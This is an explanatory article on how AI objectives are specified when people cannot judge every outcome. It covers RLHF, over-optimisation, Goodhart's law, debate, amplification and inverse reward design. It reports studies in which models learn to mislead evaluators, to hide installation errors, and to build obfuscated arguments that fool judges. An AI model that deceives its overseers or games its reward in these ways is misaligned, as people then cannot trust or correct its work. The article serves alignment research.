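# Specifying goals for AI when people cannot judge every outcome

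## Why an objective must cover outcomes nobody has judged

In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is a rule that gives each possible result a number, so that a computer can search for results with high numbers. The objective of a chess program might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. No such simple rule exists for a program that writes letters, summarises contracts or manages a company's purchasing. Developers of these systems therefore ask people which results are better and use the answers to set the numbers. Choosing these numbers well is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want.

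*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight of advanced AI ultimately depends on what people judge to be good or bad, and warns that the human judge is becoming the weakest part of that oversight as outputs grow longer and more complex. But an objective has to assign a number to every result the system might reach, and even people who never tired could judge only a small part of those results. For the rest, the number comes from a formula somebody wrote or from a trained model's extrapolation. A system that searches hard for high numbers may well end up among these unjudged results, and alignment researchers disagree about how an objective could still follow people's wishes there.

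### Outcomes, true preferences and proxies

An *outcome* is anything a person might judge, such as a chatbot's answer, a plan, or a whole future state of the world. *True preferences*, written r*, are how good each outcome really is by the standards of the people concerned, whether or not they can tell. If a bridge design has a hidden flaw, r* is low for that design even if every engineer admires it. The *proxy objective*, written r̂ ("r-hat"), is the score the AI actually optimises. A programmer may write it by hand, or a computer may learn it from human judgements.

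A proxy can assign the wrong value to every outcome and still be harmless if it ranks the outcomes correctly. For this reason, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified when it does not preserve r*'s ordering. The survey calls the difference r* − r̂ at a particular output the "proxy gap".

The *base distribution* is the range of outputs or actions that a person or a starting model produces before any optimisation, each with its probability. If an unoptimised language model answers the same question a thousand times, the mix of replies approximates its base distribution for that question. The concept matters because most of the outputs human judges have seen are of this kind.

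Writing r* assumes that there is a fact about what people prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption for many of the ratings that developers collect. It argues, from sixty years of research in psychology and survey methodology, that people may construct a preference when someone asks for one, in which case the rating does not measure anything stable. Where that is right, r* has no definite value for the outcome, and even reading people's minds perfectly would not supply one.

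### Four ways for a judgement to be missing

The *scoring gap* is the set of outcomes for which no reliable human judgement exists. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a related distinction in the discussion under the post *formal inner alignment prospectus*. In a well-defined optimisation problem, the search algorithm has all the information it needs to score each candidate. In what Demski calls optimisation under uncertainty, some of that information is missing, and the algorithm has to fill it in somehow.

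The simplest reason is that there are too many possible outcomes for people to judge. A person with ten errands can do them in 3,628,800 different orders, and could compare any two of the routes on a map but will never compare them all. AI agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that because developers build agents to carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single replies.

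In other cases the judge lacks a relevant fact. A shopper who asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may not learn whether the advice was sound until the set arrives, but the shop usually asks for a rating before then. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation, with a larger language model standing in for the raters, and then had paid participants shop with its help. The participants rated the service at 3.74 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the item, was 64 per cent. The study also gave each participant's purchase decision a score of −1 for an item that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item. The average was −0.16, so participants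 would have done better, on average, to buy nothing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the general form of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If two installations fail and the assistant hides the errors from one of them, a user who takes a clean screen as a good sign will prefer that one. Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, unlimited comparisons of this kind teach a system to do whatever looks best to the judge.

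A judge may also see the whole outcome and fail to understand it. A car owner with two quotes for a gearbox repair can compare the prices and the tone of the letters, but usually not the diagnoses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effect of training a model to win such judges' approval. After the training, the human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on a question-answering task and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on a programming task. The model's wrong answers had become more convincing, but its performance on the tasks had not improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that on tasks this hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness, so training directly on approval is not enough.

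Finally, an outcome may resemble nothing that anyone has judged before. For example, a will from 1985 might leave "my letters and photographs" to a niece. The wording was clear when the owner signed it, but it doesn't settle who inherits an online account that holds forty thousand pictures and the correspondence of a business. A learned score has the same problem when a system produces text unlike the examples the score was learned from, and the danger is greater because the result still looks like an ordinary score. Superficial correlates of quality dominate the score for such text, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, list flattery of the user and excessive length as documented results.

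These causes need different remedies. More ratings would help with the errands, because a model can learn from a sample of routes and generalise to the others. They would do little for the gearbox, because a thousand more car owners would probably make the same mistake, and the score would then reproduce it with greater statistical confidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly classes judges' partial view of the facts as a tractable problem and their inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental one.

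### From comparisons to an optimised model

The standard way to build a proxy objective from human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then learns from examples of good replies that people have written. This produces the starting model, whose replies form the base distribution.

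People then compare replies in pairs, which is often much easier than writing a good one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. People who can't write poetry can still have an opinion on that. Liu and colleagues give a factual example. Asked to name the South African president, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second reply.

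Many such choices together train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to the choices. For two replies a and b to the same prompt:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(a) − r̂(b))))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons cannot fix an absolute level. The finished reward model returns a number for any text, including text from the scoring gap. This makes it useful, since nobody could rate every reply by hand, but it also creates problems.

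Optimisation comes last. The developers adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. If they pursued the highest average score and nothing else, Liu and colleagues explain, the model might drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The developers therefore charge for the drift. Let π₀ be the base distribution and π the new distribution of replies. The objective is then to maximise

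E[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r̂] is the average proxy score of replies drawn from π. The second term is the *KL penalty*, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over replies drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the new model often produces replies that the old one rarely did. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

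This problem has an exact solution, which the economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a constant η for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r̂(y) − β(1 + log(π(y)/π₀(y))) + η = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

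where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Optimisation thus takes the base distribution and multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r̂/β). When β is large, this factor is nearly the same for every reply and little changes. As β shrinks towards zero, even a tiny lead in score turns into an enormous factor, and almost all the probability ends up on the top-scoring reply. *Optimisation pressure* is the general name for how far selection for a high score moves behaviour away from the base distribution. In this formula, a smaller β means more of it.

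### Three answers to one question

Gans gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Call them A, B and C.

| Answer | Base probability | True value r* | Proxy score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The true value is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The proxy score gives this probability a weight of 60 per cent and a spurious feature the other 40 per cent. The preference data happened to reward this feature, which has no real bearing on quality. Answer C has the feature in full (1.0), while A has 0.2 and B has 0.3.

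A random draw from the base distribution earns 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743 on average. The answer with the top score is C, which earns 0.4. A perfect optimiser of this score therefore does much worse than a model that ignores the score.

Anyone who checked the proxy score against a sample of the model's usual answers would get little warning of a problem and would probably approve the score. Among answers drawn from the base distribution, the proxy score and the true value have a correlation of about 0.88, because A beats B on both and C hardly ever appears.

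The formula for π also gives the results between the two extremes:

| β | Probability of C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The true value rises, peaks near β = 0.035, and then falls. Below a β of about 0.0083, the optimised model is worse than the starting model. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true value falls.

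True value rises at first because the easiest way to raise the average score is to move probability from B to A, and A really is better. By β = 0.035, B has less than 2 per cent of the probability left, so the only change that can still raise the score appreciably is to move probability from A to C. True value then falls, because this change gains 0.02 in score but loses 0.5 in true value. Optimisation first makes the improvements that the score measures correctly, and once these run out, it can raise the score further only through the score's mistakes.

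Because the numbers are invented, the example shows that a score which looks good on familiar outputs can lead to a bad result, but not how often this happens. If C had the spurious feature at 0.9 instead of 1.0, its proxy score would be 0.60, A would rank first, and full optimisation would achieve 0.9. The value of full optimisation in this example therefore depends on a small error in the score of an answer that appears once in fifty draws.

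### Goodhart's law

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Demski writes in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that maximising a slightly wrong objective often gives results that are more than slightly wrong.

Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting for a high score does no damage. The damage depends on how the errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours. In Gans's example, the proxy score understates A by 0.28 and overstates C by 0.24. It therefore overrates C relative to A by 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 by which A is really better, so C scores higher.

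A search for high scores is likely to find the one answer with an error of this sort. An outcome can have a high r̂ because its true value is high or because the score errs in its favour, and selection by r̂ alone cannot separate the two. A wider search also turns up more unusual candidates. A single draw from the base distribution produces C 2 per cent of the time, but the highest-scoring of a hundred draws is C 87 per cent of the time. A real language model has vastly more than three possible replies, so there are many more whose scores could be badly wrong.

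*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional variant, the score is the true value plus noise, so the top scorer is partly lucky. In the extremal variant, the score tracks the true value over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the causal variant, someone tries to raise the true value by acting on the measure, such as warming a thermometer to heat a room. In the adversarial variant, another agent knows the measure and games it. Gans's example seems closest to a mix of the regressional and extremal variants.

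An imperfect score can still be useful, as the upper rows of the second table show. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will bring about a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about r*. It also proves, in the same model, that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Optimising a flawed score does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work in which the true reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers, depending on the conditions. Measurements are needed to determine which of these patterns real reward models follow.

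There are six main positions on this problem, and each would change a different part of how an AI is given its goal. The first would improve the judge, for example through debate, in which opposing arguments help a weaker judge to assess a stronger model's answer, as described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The second would have the AI treat its stated goal as evidence about what the designers wanted. The third is pessimism, formalised by Hahami and colleagues, which gives an outcome a lower score the less certain its value is. The fourth would keep the score but optimise it less strongly, for instance with the quantiliser that Demski discusses in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution. *The Pointers Problem* presents the fifth, that an objective would have to refer to objects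 in people's own picture of the world, because those are what people value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents the sixth, which would no longer require a complete ranking of outcomes, because people hold competing values that leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable.

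## Extend human judgement with help, argument or further reflection

The most direct response to a missing score is to improve the judge. On this view, human judgement is the right source for the score, but people judge in a hurry, without the relevant facts or anyone to point out what they have missed, so the right score for an unrated outcome is the one a rater would give with enough help. Methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system's work are called *scalable oversight*.

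*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by what a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they can only recognise success, which is enough for RLHF. Scalable oversight is for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge without help.

Suppose an AI writes a 300-page report concluding that an old dam can safely hold another two metres of water. The developers want to reward the AI for sound reports, so somebody has to score this one. The rater is intelligent and conscientious, but isn't an engineer and has one afternoon to judge it.

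### Help from earlier models

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem from answers to easier ones. For example, a rater who cannot judge whether a dam is safe can ask whether the engineers tested the foundation rock, whether the flood estimate covers enough years, and whether the dam is safe if both answers are yes. A model answers these smaller questions, and the rater combines the answers into a verdict. The developers then train the model to give that verdict directly, and the improved model helps the rater with harder questions.

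*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Training is repeated, and each new model learns to imitate a person who has access to the previous one. If the first model imitates a person thinking for ten minutes, and a person can ask each model ten questions, the second model imitates the work of 11 ten-minute sessions. The third imitates 111 and the fourth 1,111, although no person works for more than ten minutes at a time.

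These figures assume perfect imitation. In practice, an error in one model can enter the next through any of the ten answers. The rater also has to think of the right questions. If the rater never thinks to ask whether the spillway gates (which release flood water) will open under the higher pressure, the models that imitate the rater will probably omit that question too.

Also in 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* using the help to produce ratings instead of answers. In their scheme, recursive reward modelling, developers train an agent on a user's ratings, much as in RLHF, and that agent then helps the user rate the next agent's work. For the dam, developers might first train one agent to check calculations and another to summarise geological surveys, since a rater can judge short examples of both. The rater then scores whole reports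 with the help of these two agents, and developers use the scores to train the agent that writes the reports.

Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They note that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. Checking a bare answer such as "the dam is safe" is as hard as working it out, although asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again.

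Rating is attractive because, unlike imitation, it lets an agent find solutions no person would have suggested. Leike and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which turned a game in favour of the Go program AlphaGo. But with rating, every agent in the sequence optimises a learned score, so over-optimisation can occur at every level. If the calculation checker has learned to sound thorough while missing errors in units, the report writer can earn full marks for reports that contain those errors.

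### How one check can settle thousands of claims

Debate relies on an opponent to find errors. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Both systems can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched, and after training the developers need only the opening answer.

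Suppose the dam report depends on 4,096 calculations and measurements, and the rater needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 341 hours. In a debate, Alice defends the report by splitting it into halves and asserting that both are correct. Bob names a half that he says contains an error, and Alice splits that half again. After twelve rounds, one item remains for the rater to check. If the report is sound, that item is correct whichever halves Bob chose, and he loses. If the report contains an error, Bob can choose the half containing it in every round, so that the rater ends up checking the item that is wrong.

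Checking one calculation picked at random would give the rater almost no information about the other 4,095. But if a capable opponent who gains from exposing an error picks the calculation, the check is evidence about all of them, because the opponent would have picked a different one if it offered a better chance of exposing an error. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but an amateur can learn something about it by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score.

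The method also works for claims that are not simple lists. There are six primes below 16. If Alice says there are seven, she has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and one of these counts must be wrong. Bob points to the wrong count, and Alice splits that range the same way. After four splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, such as "15 is prime", which the judge can test.

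Debate also means the rater doesn't have to think of every question, because Bob can bring up the spillway gates. Irving and colleagues see this as debate's apparent advantage over amplification, but they add that training the questioner as an adversary could give amplification the same advantage.

Their main theorem uses two classes from the theory of computation. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question ("polynomial time"). It is in PSPACE if the program's memory grows no faster than that, however long the program runs. PSPACE contains problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the correct answer. The answer to a question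 q is yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can choose an opening statement that lets her answer any reply from Bob, and then any reply after that, until the judge accepts. A judge who sees only one answer with its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

The judge does not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge must look at is proportional only to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20.

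These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a program that always applies its rule correctly. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. With human judges, the method depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. In their first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

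### When the judge is wrong about the last claim

A smaller tree shows how much depends on the final check. Suppose the dam is safe only if its structure is sound and flood water can escape, and that each of these depends on two further claims:

| Part of the argument | Claim | Truth | Rater's verdict if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure is sound | The foundation rock is strong enough | True | True |
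| Structure is sound | Seepage stays within limits | True | True |
| Flood water can escape | The flood estimate is high enough | True | True |
| Flood water can escape | The gates open under the higher pressure | False | True |

Bob correctly challenges the claim that flood water can escape, and then the claim about the gates. The rater wrongly accepts the claim about the gates, so Alice wins and an unsafe report gets full marks. The rater would have judged the other three claims correctly, but none of those judgements affected the result.

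A sound report can also lose the debate, because Bob can win by reaching a true claim that the rater would wrongly reject. If the rater has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging each claim, a tree of 4,096 claims has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one such error. A debater that learns to predict the rater's errors can steer the debate towards one, much as optimisation favoured the overrated answer in Gans's example.

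If the judge errs because a fact is missing, Alice, the honest debater, can supply it and continue the debate. Irving and colleagues let a debate end only when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. They worry more about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and suggest a majority vote of several judges. A vote helps with errors that vary between judges, but not with a misconception that most people share.

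Chance events are a separate problem for debate. Suppose the safety argument includes a simulation of a century of rainfall. Alice could choose the weather so that each day looks ordinary but the century as a whole is implausibly dry. Bob would have no single day to challenge. Irving and colleagues leave open how a debate should handle such cases.

### Errors that nobody can find

In the 4,096-step report, Bob won because he knew where the error was. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates with human debaters and judges in which honest debaters often could not win this way. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error, and the honest debater could be sure the error existed without being able to locate it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

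They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false. To say reliably which one, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on that being hard. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can't find the false step either and doesn't need to.

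Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they describe a general method for doing so. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

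To the rater, a long argument with a hidden error looks much like an honest one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains an error somewhere, and nearly every step the rater checks is correct. If only one of 4,096 steps is wrong, a random check has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a rater can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believe that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90 per cent confident, yet be unable to write out steps that a layperson could verify.

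One way round the problem is to make the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

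Alice earns points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Suppose Bob gives the claim "flood water can escape" a probability of 30 per cent. Alice says this is too low and breaks the claim into parts. Bob's probabilities for the parts imply 90 per cent for the whole. Alice gains in proportion to the difference of 60 percentage points, and would have lost as much if she had said 30 per cent was too high. In the last round, Bob's probability is compared with a human judgement instead. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob recovers all the points she lost earlier.

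Now suppose that a dishonest Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. These estimates agree with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Because she cannot locate the error, she also has little basis for faulting his uncertainty. If she pursues one subclaim, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is then off by only 10 points. If she hides the error again at the next level, the difference falls to about 1 point.

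This defence would also defeat honest arguments that depend on every detail being right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be *stable*. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. (An earlier preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong. The current version corrects this.) If a conclusion needs all ten chapters of a report to be right, making one randomly chosen chapter wrong gives each chapter an error probability of 0.1 but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

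An honest prover can win under this protocol if it can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to break up the problem. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, but it holds on average over many questions. Bob may also need more computing power than Alice. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the result is useful only when q is small. If the only known argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects the conclusion even when both debaters know it is true.

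Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove some of these limits. In their version of debate, Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or draw a subclaim at random and continue with it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published studies support a modelling assumption, when at most half do. At least a sixth of all the studies must then be misreported, so a random draw from those Alice counted as supporting has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false one. If Alice instead claims 50 studies out of 99, one error would overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so Bob can reject that argument as too sensitive.

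Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, while a full tree with 99 branches at each level has 970,299 end points. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts but assuming nothing about how people reach them.

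All these protocols treat the human's verdict on the final claim as correct. They protect the rater from errors that are hard to locate, but they don't correct a rater who misjudges the spillway gates.

### Questioning a single model

Debate also needs two models of similar ability, one of which argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses only one model. It builds on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. In outline, the model commits to the human judgements its conclusion depends on and proves that the conclusion follows from them. The verifier then checks a small sample of those judgements by asking a real person.

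The protocol for human judgements requires the conclusion to be robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. If errors in 5 per cent of the answers cannot change the conclusion, a false conclusion requires more than 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong, and a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every computation that consults an outside judge, so some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

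Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, because a conclusion that one mistaken rater could overturn has little value. They suggest that more tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help little in the dam case. If 21 people answered each of the 4,096 questions, 11 wrong answers to the question about the gates, or about one in 7,800 of all the answers, would still reverse the verdict.

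Because the prover is a computer program, a verifier can also reset it between questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another, so the model's answer to one question cannot depend on the others. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier needed about 76 judgements, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

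Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for mistakes by the person. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check in practice with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ and rejects it at the first failed check. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the model outputs.

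A reviewer's mistakes can lead to true reports being rejected. Suppose each correct check would expose a false dam report a quarter of the time, and the reviewer wants δ to be 5 per cent. A reviewer who performs 95 per cent of checks correctly needs 12 passes in a row. Even if the model answers every question adequately, the theorem then guarantees a true report only a 54 per cent chance of acceptance. At 99 per cent reliability, the reviewer needs 11 passes and the guaranteed chance rises to about 90 per cent. Breaking a review into small checks therefore helps only if people very rarely make mistakes on each check.

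### What people would conclude after long reflection

The idealised version of this position defines the objective as whatever people would conclude if they could think for as long as they needed, with all the information they wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, because the designers specify a way of finding the goal rather than the goal itself.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the designers model one human brain mathematically and specify an environment in which the modelled brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI takes its objective from the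 conclusion of that reflection.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had earlier applied the idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). It would then look for wishes that different people's extrapolated selves share. Where these selves disagree, the AI is meant to keep the options open rather than choose among them.

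Such a definition gives every outcome a score in principle, including outcomes that nobody has seen. It also corrects for ignorance, because the person reflecting would have time to learn hydraulics and find out about the gates. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that designers would not have to choose a moral theory and program it in, since the system would discover which goals people would want on reflection. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, is open to delegating even the theory of rational choice to an AI.

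But nobody can carry out centuries of reflection before the dam needs a decision, so the AI has to predict the result. This replaces the question of whether an outcome is good with the question of what certain people would say about it in circumstances that will never occur. Developers could test an AI's forecasts of what a rater will think after a week with two engineers, but they can't test a forecast of five hundred years of thought. Optimising a mistaken forecast causes the same problem as optimising any other mistaken score. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky described writing the program with ordinary programming skills as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it appeared in 2004. Amplification is a related method that is more practical because it approximates longer thought by combining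 many short sessions and checks a person's judgement along the way.

Even if the council could perfectly forecast the results of reflection, it would have to choose which process of reflection to forecast. Suppose the higher water would flood a hamlet upstream and protect a city from drought. A council member who starts by spending a year in the hamlet may end up with different values from one who starts by studying the city's water supply, and both may be satisfied with their conclusions after a century. Somebody has to choose where the members start, what they read, whom they talk to and when they stop. The council could ask its wiser future selves to make these choices, but it would first have to decide which process makes people wiser.

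This objection is weaker for matters of fact. Both council members should eventually agree about the gates, because there is a fact for them to discover. The objection is stronger for questions of value, and strongest if people construct some of their preferences while answering, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues. Different procedures would then produce different preferences, and there would be no earlier preference to show which procedure was right.

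Acting only where the procedures agree avoids an arbitrary choice, but they may agree on little. Suppose reflection that begins in the city puts raising the water first, leaving the dam alone second and removing it last, while reflection that begins in the hamlet puts leaving the dam alone first, removing it second and raising the water last. The two agree only that leaving the dam alone is better than removing it, which doesn't settle the council's question of whether to raise the water.

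## Treat the stated goal as evidence about the real one

Scalable oversight is meant to help people judge each outcome better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues look instead at how an AI should interpret the goal it receives. In their view, a stated objective is evidence about what people want, not a definition of it. Whoever wrote it had particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence about what that person wants in those situations and weak evidence about what they want in others.

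People interpret one another's instructions this way. Suppose a homeowner goes away during a heatwave and asks a neighbour to water the vegetables twice a day. If it then rains for a week, a sensible neighbour stops watering, although the owner never mentioned rain.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so her objective rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. The lava's score is whatever her formula happens to produce, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

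### Working back from the objective to the designer's wishes

Inverse reward design asks which true preferences would have led Alice to write the objective she wrote. The method assumes that the value of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass tiles it crosses. Let w* be the true weights and ŵ the weights Alice wrote down. Let φ(ŵ) be the average feature counts of the routes a robot takes when it optimises ŵ in the environment Alice had in mind. Alice is more likely to choose weights that produce truly good behaviour there:

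P(ŵ | w*) = exp(κ w*·φ(ŵ)) / Z(w*)

The product w*·φ(ŵ) is the true value of the behaviour. The number κ measures Alice's skill: at zero she picks weights at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best ones. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is the true set of weights:

P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ w·φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

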